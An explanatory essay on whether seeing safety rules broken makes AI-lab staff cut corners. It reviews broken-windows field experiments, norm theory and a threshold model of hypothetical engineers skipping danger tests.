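# How visible norm violations spread or check safety corner-cutting inside AI labs

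## What is a safety norm in an AI lab, and when is breaking it visible?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their staff work under rules meant to keep those models from causing serious harm, such as rules on how to test a model before release. Some of these rules are now legally binding, and others are only habits. Social psychologists have spent decades studying how noticing someone else break a rule changes a person's own behavior. They have worked mostly in streets, car parks and offices, so much of what anyone can conclude about AI labs has to be inferred from other settings.

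### Two meanings of "norm"

A descriptive norm is what people in a setting do, or are perceived to do. An injunctive norm is what they are perceived to approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, insisted on distinguishing the two because they influence people for different reasons. People treat common behavior as evidence of what is sensible, and they respond to approval and disapproval because they expect social reward or punishment. Since people mostly do what they approve of, the two norms usually coincide and are easy to confuse.

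Injunctive and descriptive norms can also conflict. Suppose a lab's written policy requires every model to go through a full set of danger tests before release, including tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Everyone on the release team knows that the last two models went out with some of the tests unfinished. Managers still praise the policy, and most of the staff would say that skipping tests is wrong. The injunctive norm is therefore intact, but the descriptive norm is to finish the tests when there is time. An engineer running a week late on the third release can find support for finishing the tests or for skipping some. Cialdini and colleagues argued that people in this situation tend to follow whichever norm has their attention at that moment.

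The engineer may be wrong about the earlier releases. Descriptive norms depend on what people believe others do, so a false rumor about skipped tests can shift them too.

### What the rules consist of

An AI company's most formal safety rules are in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one since September 2023. Most of the policies are based on "capability thresholds", descriptions of abilities that would call for stronger protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A company tests its models against the thresholds, and if a model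 crosses one, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back.

The twelve policies bind their companies to different degrees. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven included an intention to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. Its absence from the other five matters for corner-cutting because half-hearted testing produces a table of scores that looks much like one from thorough testing.

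Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but that has partly changed for the largest developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to creating, implementing and updating one (*AI Act Documents*). In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets both sets of requirements, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A lab that ignores its own framework may therefore be breaking the law as well as a promise.

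According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company begins pre-release testing with tests it can run on many models with little effort. Low scores can help rule out a dangerous ability, but high scores do not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also weighs slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. It then makes a final decision by judging all the evidence together. This is reasonable, but it means that two competent people could disagree about whether a given round of testing was complete.

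The results go into a system card (some companies say "model card"), the report on a model's tests and risks that a company publishes with a release. Anthropic also publishes "risk reports" every three to six months. These overlap with system cards but also assess the overall level of risk, as the research organization GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Other rules cover unreleased models. Security rules protect the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed access logs among its measures. Labs also limit what their own staff and systems may do with a model, since a capable model can do damage before it is released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training, after early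 evidence that a coming model might reach the company's highest threshold for cyberattack skills. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for worrying conduct by employees and models. If this works, the logs will record some breaches that would previously have gone unseen.

Careful researchers do some things that no document covers, such as reading the transcripts when a score looks odd or telling another team that a filter failed. Because these habits aren't written down, they can fade without anyone being able to point to a breach.

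Safety culture is the usual name for the shared beliefs and habits that decide how an organization treats risk in practice. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) supplied the standard definition: the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The advisers divided safety culture into the framework that management provides and the attitudes of staff in responding to that framework. They thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. They also expected readers would all say they already did this, so they wanted visible signs for judging the underlying attitudes.

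One such sign is a policy that puts safety ahead of production schedules when the two conflict. The EU code of practice applies some of this thinking to AI. According to a 2025 summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's examples of a healthy risk culture include leaders who set the tone and internal reporting channels that people use and that lead to a proper response.

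### When a missing test is a violation, and when it is not

Corner-cutting means knowingly skipping or weakening a safety step to save time, effort or money, so it excludes honest errors. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines an error as an action or decision the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. An engineer who accidentally runs last month's version of a test has made an error, while one who runs only a tenth of the questions to meet a launch date has cut a corner. HSE says that sabotage is rare and that most people who violate a procedure are trying to get the job done efficiently.

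Safety specialists differ on which failures count as violations. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, guidance from an oil and gas industry group, treats breaking a rule through misunderstanding as a type of non-compliance. HSE classes failures caused by poor training as mistakes and warns that observers often take them for violations. HPOG also includes cases where nobody can finish the job while following the rules strictly, and cases where people break rules for the employer's benefit. Both seem likely in a lab that is hurrying toward a release. If a test takes three weeks and the schedule allows two, nobody can run it in full on time, and a person who shortens it is probably trying to help the company.

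A breach can also become so common that it is the descriptive norm. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, calls a breach a "routine violation" when it is commonplace and most members of a workplace commit it.

Some departures from a rule are legitimate because someone with the authority to grant an exception has allowed it in a particular case, while the rule stays in force for everyone else. Anthropic allows for something similar. When its safeguards deviate from what it described in a risk report, even temporarily, it commits to disclosing the noteworthy cases, generally in a later report. A colleague who notices the deviation may wait months for the published explanation.

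An openly revised rule is different again, because the old requirement no longer binds anyone. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and lists each in a public changelog. The first version required the company to repeat its comprehensive assessment after three months' worth of improvements to a trained model. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. A team that let four months pass would have broken the rule before that change but complied with it afterward.

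Bigger revisions leave more room for disagreement. Anthropic (2026) presented its February rewrite as the product of more than two years' experience with the policy. The company had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Some of its new targets are public goals and "not hard commitments", so missing one would be a failure but not a breach. An employee who approves of the reasoning will see an open revision, while one who does not may think the company weakened a rule under pressure, even though it followed its procedure for changing it.

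A researcher who opens the results page for a new model and finds the biology test missing cannot tell why from the page alone. Somebody may have forgotten the test or dropped it to save a week, the responsible executive may have approved a substitute, or the requirement may have changed last month. To find out which, the researcher would need to know what another person intended, or know about a decision that the researcher had no part in.

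Reading the policy may not help much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. The median framework earned about 18% of the available score. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2024, after it replaced the test tasks named in its policy with others it considered stronger. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it later acknowledged that the old text could be read as requiring a change to the policy first. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described another change as a quiet retreat, while the company said it came from a defined process. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, an outside reader's clause-by-clause review of the public documents,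 found one probable breach and one case that could not be settled because the terms were undefined.

This uncertainty affects how a breach might spread. If people respond to what they believe others are doing, a proper exception that nobody explains could weaken a rule about as much as a real violation would. Conversely, staff who assume that every apparent breach was authorized may not notice real corner-cutting.

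### Who can see a breach

A violation is visible when other people bound by the same rule can see it or learn of it. Colleagues are the clearest example, because they work under the same rule, will face the same choice at the next release, and see things that are never made public. But some colleagues see more than others. Anthropic used to promise the fully unredacted version of its risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised that version to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report suspected non-compliance, anonymously if they prefer, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. The company may tell the public about a serious and substantiated case but has not committed to doing so. The board and the person who reported a breach could therefore know about it while most of the staff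 have never heard of it.

Labs are bound only by their own safety frameworks, but they have reasons to watch whether competitors follow theirs. A lab that sees a competitor release a model without the usual tests learns something about what the industry tolerates and how far its own caution will set it back. Anthropic's policy makes one of its commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their level of risk reduction or delay its own work until it can. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition is met.

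The public, including regulators and customers, can punish a lab's breach but cannot copy it, and also sees the least. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) described labs' safety measures and testing procedures as opaque to outsiders, and warned that models a company uses only internally could remain invisible to regulators. Companies can choose to give outsiders access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their own operations. Unlike a routine inspection, the assessment covered only companies that chose to take part.

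How widely a breach becomes known depends a good deal on which rule somebody broke. Colleagues, competitors and journalists can all notice the same day if a model launches without a system card, but perhaps half a dozen people know when a team runs a shortened test. Labs have had lapses of the more public kind, and rivals and critics have reacted to them.

After seeing the last two launches breach the testing policy, the engineer with the late release might decide that the policy is a formality, or might be alarmed and finish every test. Field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen made the first reaction famous, but psychologists also have reason to expect the second. Does seeing a breach make people less likely to follow a rule or more likely, and under what conditions?

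## What do people do when they see that others have broken a rule?

In most field experiments on this question, people who saw that others had broken a rule became more likely to break one themselves. Early estimates of this effect were large, but later studies with many more people found smaller effects. In Seattle, a visible mess barely changed the rate of theft but made people less willing to help. None of these studies took place in an AI lab.

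Researchers distinguish two versions of the effect. In a same-norm effect, seeing a rule broken makes people more willing to break that same rule, as when litter leads to more litter. In a cross-norm effect (called the "cross-norm inhibition effect" in the original papers), it makes them more willing to break a different rule, so litter might lead to theft. In an AI lab, an engineer who learns that a colleague shortened a biology test might shorten the same test at the next release, or become careless about who can access the model weights.

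### Six experiments in Groningen

The idea that small breaches lead to bigger ones is older than the experiments. In 1982 James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued in *The Atlantic* that when nobody repairs a broken window, people conclude that nobody cares and break more of them. Their broken windows theory also described a slower process in which residents who see disorder become afraid, keep to themselves and stop confronting troublemakers, so the neighborhood can no longer control itself. In the mid-1990s New York's mayor and police commissioner ran a campaign against graffiti and petty crime based on the theory. Petty crime fell, but there is little evidence that the campaign was the main reason. Disorder and crime tend to occur in the same places, but either could be causing the other.

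Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, avoided this problem by creating the disorder themselves. In ordinary public places in Groningen, they showed some people a setting where others seemed to have broken a rule, and showed other people the same setting in good order. A hidden observer counted how many in each group broke a second rule that was inconvenient or costly to follow.

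| Place | Sign that others had broken a rule | Rule people could then break | People observed (order, disorder) | Broke it in order | Broke it in disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley with parked bicycles | Graffiti, despite a sign against it | No littering | 77, 77 | 33% | 69% |
| Car park entrance | Bicycles locked to a fence, despite a sign | No entry through the fence | 44, 49 | 27% | 82% |
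| Parking garage | Four stray shopping carts, despite a request to return them | No littering | 60, 60 | 30% | 58% |
| Bicycle shed near a station | Sound of illegal fireworks | No littering | 50, 46 | 52% | 80% |
| Mailbox | Graffiti on the mailbox | No stealing | 71, 60 | 13% | 27% |
| Mailbox | Litter on the ground | No stealing | 71, 72 | 13% | 25% |

In the littering experiments, people returned to their bicycle or car to find a flyer from a nonexistent sportswear shop on the handlebar or under the wiper. The alley had no trash can, so anyone who didn't want to litter had to carry the flyer away. In the mailbox experiment, an envelope with a visible 5-euro note hung out of the slot, and passers-by could push it in, leave it or take it.

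The broken rules varied a good deal in authority. The request to return shopping carts came from a private company and carried no penalty, while setting off fireworks in the weeks before New Year's Eve was illegal and carried a 60-euro fine. People could react to the fireworks violation even though they only heard it.

The car park experiment produced the largest effect. A temporary fence closed the main entrance except for a gap of about 50 centimeters. One sign sent people on a 200-meter detour, and another banned locking bicycles to the fence. 27% of people stepped through the gap when four bicycles stood a meter away from the fence, and 82% did when the researchers locked the bicycles to it. The two rules had more in common here than in the other experiments, since both came from the local police and concerned the same fence. People may have decided that nobody took the rules about this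 fence seriously, which would be a much narrower reaction than a general loss of respect for rules.

The theft results are the most striking, but they rest on few incidents. The percentages come from 9 thefts among 71 people at the clean mailbox, 16 among 60 with graffiti and 18 among 72 with litter. Both comparisons use the same 71 people, so if that group happened to include unusually few thieves, both effects would look too big. Keizer and colleagues reported p-values of 0.035 for graffiti and 0.047 for litter. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the disorder had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. However, the test statistic printed for the litter comparison gives a p-value of about 0.06 on the standard two-sided calculation. On that calculation, one more theft at the clean mailbox would have raised the graffiti p-value to about 0.07.

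Keizer and colleagues concluded that disorder weakens people's wish to behave appropriately. They doubted that people stole because they were less afraid of the police. The Groningen police generally tolerated littering but not stealing, so litter gave passers-by little reason to think they could get away with theft.

Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, raised doubts about how Keizer and colleagues had collected and analyzed their data. They called the studies quasi-experiments because individuals were not randomly assigned to see the graffiti. Something else that differed between the sessions could therefore have affected the counts, although the researchers tried to keep the weather and time of day the same. Wicherts and Bakker also objected that the studies had no written protocols for scoring behavior and no checks that two observers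 would score the same person alike. An observer who can see the graffiti knows which result the researchers expect when deciding whether a flyer left on a nearby bicycle counts as litter.

Their statistical objections concerned false positives. People in the same alley may influence one another, which would make ten dropped flyers weaker evidence than ten independent decisions. Looking at the results during data collection, or running many tests, also raises the chance that some difference will appear significant by luck.

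These objections weaken the theft results more than the other results, because a couple of misjudged passers-by would have changed the conclusion about stealing. It would take many misjudged flyers to produce a gap of 33% against 69% among 154 people. Researchers elsewhere have since repeated both kinds of experiment.

### Smaller effects in later studies

For *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015) put flyers on bicycles at two student dormitories in Munich. A week later they repeated this after scattering rubbish bags, bottles and cardboard boxes around the parking areas. Littering rose from 35% to 54%, a same-norm effect similar in size to the Groningen results. The order of the sessions is a weakness, because students who found a second pointless flyer may have dropped it out of irritation. Keuschnigg and Wolbring acknowledged this and said they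 kept the order to replicate the original study directly.

The researchers also watched people waiting at red pedestrian lights with no traffic coming. Of those who saw someone else cross on red, 45% crossed too, compared with 18% of those who saw nobody cross. The researchers did not stage these crossings, and only 29 people witnessed one. The lights were near public transport stops, so some people may have crossed together because they were all hurrying from the same train. Litter beside the light had no significant effect of its own. If the jaywalking result holds up, seeing someone break the same rule mattered more than seeing litter.

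Their third experiment used a "lost" letter in front of a mailbox, with 5, 10 or 100 euros showing through the envelope's window. In the disorder condition, they attached two wrecked bicycles to a nearby railing. Across 540 passers-by, theft rose from 13% without the bicycles to 20% with them. The increase was clearest for 5 euros (from 10% to 21%), weaker for 10 euros and absent for 100 euros.

Keuschnigg and Wolbring took this to mean that surroundings sway people when they have little at stake personally, while larger stakes make them weigh the actual consequences. That is plausible, and would reassure anyone worried about serious violations. But each group had only 90 passers-by, so the margin of error on the 100-euro result is about ten percentage points either way, nearly as large as the whole effect for 5 euros.

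Keuschnigg and Wolbring chose places in Munich that differed in "social capital", roughly how well people know and trust one another. A messy parking area had a larger effect at the close-knit dormitory, where the share of students who littered rose from 24% to 48%, than at the other dormitory, where it rose from 46% to 62%. Helping and jaywalking followed a similar pattern, but theft rose mainly in the less cohesive district. Keuschnigg and Wolbring called this evidence suggestive, which seems right because it comes from a handful of locations.

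*Revisiting Broken Windows* (Volker, 2017) repeated and extended the Groningen work on a much larger scale, with 12,528 people in 84 field experiments across 33 neighborhoods. The absolute effect of disorder was smaller than the original studies suggested, and it varied by neighborhood and by personal characteristics. The Groningen percentages therefore seem closer to the top of the plausible range than to typical values.

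Research on broken windows theory as a whole has been even less favorable. Systematic reviews by O'Brien, Farrell and Welsh, summarized in the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Broken Windows Do—and Do Not—Matter*, found little support for the theory or for zero-tolerance policing. Their conclusion is compatible with a real but modest short-term effect on passers-by, because a neighborhood's crime rate depends on much more than their immediate reactions.

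### The lost letters of Seattle

Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, set out to repeat the theft experiment in an American city. Pairs of observers sat at cafés or nearby and watched a stamped letter with a visible 5-dollar bill, which lay on the sidewalk close to a mailbox. In the clean condition, they removed any litter and put out a hand-painted "Yard Sale" board. In the disorder condition, the board had graffiti on it and litter lay around the mailbox. They recorded 2,786 passers-by at 13 locations.

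Unlike Keizer and colleagues, who had counted leaving the envelope and mailing it together as "not stealing", Lanfear recorded the two separately.

| What passers-by did | Clean (1,537 people) | Disorder (1,249 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Walked past | 1,359 (88.4%) | 1,150 (92.1%) |
| Mailed the letter | 153 (10.0%) | 77 (6.2%) |
| Stole the letter | 25 (1.6%) | 22 (1.8%) |

Theft hardly changed, while mailing fell by more than a third. There were only 47 thefts in total, so the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 90%. A moderate increase is therefore possible, but a doubling, as in Groningen, is unlikely.

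The comparison changes if one excludes everyone who walked past. In the clean condition, 25 of the 178 people who picked up the letter stole it (14%). In the disorder condition, 22 of the 99 who picked it up stole it (22%). Someone who saw only these figures might think that disorder had made people more dishonest.

That would be a mistake, since the thieves' share of the people who picked up a letter rose mainly because fewer people mailed it. If people in the disorder condition had mailed the letter as often as people in the clean one, there would have been about 124 mailings instead of 77. The 22 thieves would then have made up 15% of those who picked up a letter, and nearly all of the increase would disappear. With the actual 77 mailings and the theft rate from the clean condition, the thieves' share would still have been about 21%.

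Even this rise is statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.082. The evidence for the drop in mailing is much stronger, but its cause is uncertain. Litter and graffiti may have distracted people, so that fewer of them noticed the letter. Lanfear argued against this because distraction would have reduced theft too, but there were too few thefts to settle the matter.

The 14% and 22% figures matter most to the letter's owner because they are the chances that a given letter was eventually stolen, since every letter that left the sidewalk was either mailed or stolen. About one passer-by in nine picked up the letter in the clean condition, compared with about one in thirteen in the disorder condition. Lanfear proposed that disorder can increase crime in this way without making anyone more inclined to steal, because an opportunity that nobody removes stays open for longer.

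The Munich figures support the part about helping. There too, fewer people mailed the letter when the wrecked bicycles were present (12%, against 19% without them). But theft also rose, from 36 of 270 people to 55 of 270, so less helping can't fully explain the Munich results. It can't explain the Groningen thefts either, because Keizer and colleagues counted the people who left the envelope alone in their totals.

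### If breaches mainly discourage repair

Many useful acts in an AI lab resemble mailing a stranger's letter. A researcher notices that a filter has failed and tells the team that runs it, or asks why the biology results are missing from a report. This may take ten minutes, it is often nobody's assigned job, and no one would blame the researcher for not doing it. If visible breaches affected lab staff as the mess affected people in Seattle, they would mostly reduce acts of this kind. Staff would cut no more corners than before, but more of those shortcuts would go uncorrected until release.

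A drop in each person's chance of reporting a problem could add up across a group. If ten people in turn come across a shortened test, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the rate at which people mailed the letter in clean surroundings, there is a 35% chance that nobody does. If each person's chance falls to 6.2%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 53%. Real colleagues don't act independently and their reporting rates are surely different, so only the direction of the change should be taken seriously.

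Managers who count reported violations could easily mistake a fall in reporting for an improvement in conduct. Anthropic's board, for example, receives quarterly updates on reports of suspected non-compliance. Few reports in a quarter could mean either that staff followed the rules or that they had stopped bothering to report violations. The time between someone first noticing a fault and someone fixing it would probably be more informative than the number of reports.

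No lab has published data showing whether this happens. The effect may be weaker than in Seattle, because employees are paid to care about the product, while a passer-by owes the owner of a letter nothing. On the other hand, an employee who reports a colleague's shortcut risks much more than someone who posts a letter.

### How far a breach spreads to other rules

*Contagious Dishonesty* (Gulino and Masera, 2023) examined whether news of corruption affects everyday honesty, using data from supermarkets in the Italian provinces of Modena and Ferrara. Customers could scan their own goods, and the stores audited some of them at random. About 14% of audits found unscanned items. In the four days after a newspaper reported a corruption scandal in the customer's own town, that rate rose by about 2.3 percentage points, or roughly 16%. According to the American Economic Association's *Scandals and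 moral breakdown* (2023), the analysis covered nearly 300,000 audits, and theft returned to its normal level after the four days.

Several details strengthen the study's indirect evidence. Before the scandals, customers from the affected towns had not been stealing more than other customers. The rate at which customers scanned too much stayed at about 6%, though it probably would have changed if the news had simply distracted people. When Gulino and Masera compared each customer's behavior at different times, the increase in stealing was still 1.8 points. The rewards and risks of stealing groceries had not changed either, and the researchers found suggestive evidence that stealing troubled people's consciences less than before.

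The list of scandals includes several convictions, one with a five-year sentence for corruption. Some shoppers had therefore just read that the authorities had punished the offender. The average effect covers both these reports and news of new accusations, so it is unclear whether punishment made any difference.

*Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) examined how different two rules can be before seeing someone break one no longer affects whether people follow the other. In a Berlin laboratory, participants were told to report the number on a marked die and were paid that many euros. Later participants saw one of these reports, either honest or false, and then did a task themselves. Separate raters had judged how different the tasks' rules were.

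When the later participants did the same die task, 64% lied after seeing an honest report and 84% after seeing a false one. A second group had to say which side of a screen contained more dots, and sometimes earned more for the wrong answer. The raters considered this rule fairly similar to the one in the die task, and seeing someone cheat raised violations by about as much, from 52% to 72%. A third group had to make a figure on the screen wait at red lights, which the raters considered the least similar rule. Violations rose only from 55% to 61%, a difference that could easily have been chance.

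In a follow-up experiment, rule-breaking spread further when participants did the die task themselves before going on to the red lights. Those who had seen someone cheat crossed 79% of the lights, against 61% for those who had seen someone act honestly. When the computer allowed only the honest answer on the die, both groups crossed 71%. People seem to have carried the bad example over to a quite different rule only when they first had the chance to copy it. An engineer in an AI lab who copies one small shortcut might likewise find the next one easier, but this is an inference from students playing games for a few euros.

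Goerg and colleagues also ran an experiment with people who thought they had an ordinary temporary job. They hired 99 workers to enter book details for a university library and paid each a fixed 30 euros. Some workers first had to collect information from newspaper articles or biographies about celebrities who had evaded taxes or been accused of it. All the workers then spent two and a half hours working unsupervised beside a box of 20 pens they did not need.

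In the version with newspaper articles, 32% of those who read about tax evasion took at least one pen, compared with 4% of those who did not. With the biographies, the figures were 25% and zero. In total, 14 of the 49 workers who read about tax evasion took pens, compared with one of the 50 who did not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their work did not suffer, however, as all four groups entered between 103 and 111 books on average. Separate raters had judged the rule against tax evasion to be closer to the rule against stealing at work than to the expectation of working hard.

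Similarity between rules might help explain why litter did not lead to theft in Seattle but news of corruption did in Italy, since corruption and shoplifting are both forms of dishonest gain. It does not explain the thefts in Groningen and Munich, where the bad examples were graffiti, litter and abandoned bicycles. If similarity does matter, a lab that tolerates one shortened safety test should worry more about its other tests than about staff starting to steal.

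### From passers-by to employees

These results make it reasonable to expect that knowing about a breach will have some influence on what staff do next. Estimates of the size of the effect range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the place and the rule, and no one has good grounds for choosing a number for an AI lab.

Keizer and colleagues made the violations in their experiments hard to miss, and in several experiments a sign stated the rule. A researcher at an AI lab who finds a test missing from a results page often can't tell whether anyone broke a rule, and that ambiguity could weaken the effect.

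Keuschnigg and Wolbring found that surroundings mattered most when the person deciding had little to gain or lose. For an engineer, skipping the last tenth of a danger test may save an afternoon and carry little risk of discovery. By that measure, the decision is closer to the 5-euro envelope than to the 100-euro one, even though it could matter enormously to the public.

Employees also have reasons to follow rules, and to ignore violations, that a stranger in an alley lacks. They will see the same colleagues tomorrow and may need a reference from them. Many who cut corners believe they are helping their employer, whereas the people who took the envelope were helping themselves. The library workers most resemble employees, but they worked alone for an afternoon and read about the misdeeds of celebrities they had never met.

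The largest gap in this evidence may be how the effect changes over time. Most of the experiments recorded a single decision, usually made within minutes of seeing the violation, and the effect on Italian shoppers faded within days. Keuschnigg and Wolbring noted that their experiments could not show how disorder accumulates over longer periods. A lab's staff may see one shortened test every few months for years. The effect might wear off between releases, or it might grow with each breach.

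Some people may also react in the opposite way, which the averages would not show. In the graffitied alley, 31% of the cyclists still carried the flyer away, and at the littered mailboxes in Seattle, 77 people picked up a stranger's letter and posted it. Since the researchers saw each person in only one condition, they could not tell whether the mess made some of them more careful.

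## Why does one violation sometimes spread and sometimes strengthen the rule?

The same violation can have both effects in the same place. Dur and Vollaard (2015), in *The power of a bad example*, studied a residential area where cleaners came far less often to a randomly chosen part for three months. Some residents began to clean up after themselves, but the tendency to litter more was stronger. Both reactions continued for some time after the experiment ended.

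Researchers have several explanations for why violations spread, but fewer for why they sometimes strengthen the rule. Which of these happens seems to depend mostly on how common the violation looks and whether anyone visibly objects to it or corrects it. The evidence that a single violation can strengthen a rule by itself is weak.

### Four explanations for spreading

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab learns that another team released a model without finishing its biology test. The engineer has to run the same test next week.

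The engineer may take the other team's decision as evidence that the test isn't worth finishing. Cialdini and colleagues described this as a shortcut, since copying what most people do usually works well and saves the effort of deciding from scratch. People also do this when no moral question is involved. Earlier researchers had seen people choose a consumer product, or look up at the sky, because others did.

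Keuschnigg and Wolbring emphasized punishment instead. They started from the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which a person breaks a rule if the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. In its simplest form, this means b > p × s, where b is the benefit, p is the chance of punishment and s is its severity. People guess p from their surroundings, and a violation that is still visible suggests that nobody prevented or punished it. If skipping the biology test saves one day, and getting caught would feel as bad as losing 20 days, skipping is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting caught is below 5%. Seeing the other team go unpunished might lower the engineer's estimate from 10% to 3%.

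Their theory also accounts for the number of earlier violations. Somebody will have to clean up a littered street anyway, so one more flyer hardly matters. People may also doubt that anyone would punish them severely for something many others have done, which lowers s. The engineer might feel that a second gap in a safety report makes little difference when the report already has one.

Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg's goal-framing theory holds that three goals compete for a person's attention: acting properly, feeling good right now, and protecting or increasing one's resources. *The reversal effect of prohibition signs* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2011) describes the wish to act properly as the weakest of the three and the most dependent on evidence that other people share it. When people see others disregard a rule, that wish weakens, and convenience or gain counts for more. They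 may then break a different rule from the one they saw broken, so the engineer might finish the biology test but neglect some other rule.

| Explanation | Can it make people break a different rule? | Prediction that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Others' conduct is evidence of what is sensible | Not by itself | One breach in a place where nearly everyone complies should reduce violations, because it draws attention to how rare they are |
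| A standing breach lowers the expected penalty | Yes | The effect should disappear where people already know the real penalty |
| One more breach adds little harm | No | The effect should grow with the harm already done, and be absent where each breach does separate harm |
| Seeing disregard weakens the wish to act properly | Yes | People should become less helpful even when nobody would punish them for not helping |

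Only the penalty and goal explanations account, without further assumptions, for why seeing one norm broken leads people to break a different one. Graffiti isn't evidence that littering is sensible, and it doesn't make a dropped flyer less harmful. The evidence explanation could also fit if people interpret a breach broadly, as drivers may have done at the Groningen fence. But the broader the interpretation, the harder it is to distinguish from a weaker wish to act properly.

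Studies of helping can help show whether penalties or goals better explain how people respond to a violation. In *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2013) left a stamped letter on the ground near a mailbox in Groningen. On a clean street, 24% of passers-by posted it. Only 10% did when the researchers put garbage bags nearby, which the city bans from its center. The researchers counted only people who had nobody within about 12 meters behind them, so those who walked on had little reason to fear disapproval from strangers.

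Keuschnigg and Wolbring saw a similar drop in Munich but thought it supported their own theory, because they see helping as a rule that people enforce through disapproval. People do seem to enforce rules less in messy surroundings. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, bystanders challenged a litterer nearly 8% of the time in clean surroundings and less than 3% of the time in dirty ones, so people who expect less disapproval in dirty surroundings are probably right. Even so, the Groningen letter result fits the goal explanation better, because so few people were there to disapprove. A mess might also distract people or put them in a bad mood, which neither theory covers.

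The evidence for another prediction of the penalty theory is mixed. Keuschnigg and Wolbring reasoned that disorder should matter most where people expect order, because elsewhere people learn nothing new from it. In the more cohesive Munich districts, 17% of people crossed on red when nobody else did and 62% when someone else did. In the less cohesive districts, the figures were 19% and 31%. However, only 13 people in the cohesive districts saw anyone cross, and theft followed the opposite pattern. Keuschnigg and Wolbring argued that when the stakes are higher, disorder sways people only if the neighborhood also seems unlikely to react. That may be true, but the theory can then accommodate either result.

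The idea that one more breach adds little harm also doesn't explain the jaywalking result well, because a pedestrian who crosses on red leaves no mess behind and doesn't make the next crossing any less dangerous.

### Ten engineers and one skipped test

These explanations concern one person's reaction to a breach. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model describes what can happen when people react to one another. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person does it too.

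In a hypothetical lab, ten engineers all have to run the same tedious danger test. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must skip the test before that engineer will. The first engineer's threshold is 0, the second's is 1, and so on up to the tenth's, which is 9. The first engineer skips the test, which is enough for the second to skip it. Those two breaches are enough for the third, and the pattern continues until all ten have skipped it.

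If the second engineer's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the others stay the same, the first engineer still skips the test, but no one follows, because everyone else needs to see at least two breaches before doing the same. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An investigator comparing the two groups would probably conclude that one had a terrible safety culture and the other had a single careless employee, even though nine of the ten engineers have the same thresholds in both groups.

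Visibility and punishment can change the outcome just as sharply.

| Second engineer's threshold | What happens | Engineers who skip the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone learns of every breach | 10 |
| 1 | The fifth engineer skips the test secretly | 5 |
| 1 | Managers openly punish the first breach, which raises everyone else's threshold by 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Managers do this only after six breaches, which raises the remaining thresholds by 1 | 6 |
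| 2 | Everyone learns of every breach | 1 |
| 2 | A false rumor adds one breach to the number people believe in | 10 |
| 2 | The first breach goes unpunished, which lowers everyone else's threshold by 1 | 10 |

When the fifth engineer keeps the breach secret, the others know of only four, so the sixth engineer, whose threshold is 5, doesn't join in. The rumor has the opposite effect. Once the two engineers whose thresholds are 2 believe it and break the rule, there are three real breaches, which are enough to bring in everyone else even if the rumor turns out to be false.

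Punishment stops the spread in this example only if colleagues hear about it. If everyone knows about the first breach but managers punish it privately, the thresholds stay the same and all ten engineers skip the test.

Nobody knows the thresholds of real engineers, which probably change from week to week. The model also leaves out anyone who sees a colleague skip a test and becomes more careful. Still, it gives a good reason not to judge people's attitudes by counting violations.

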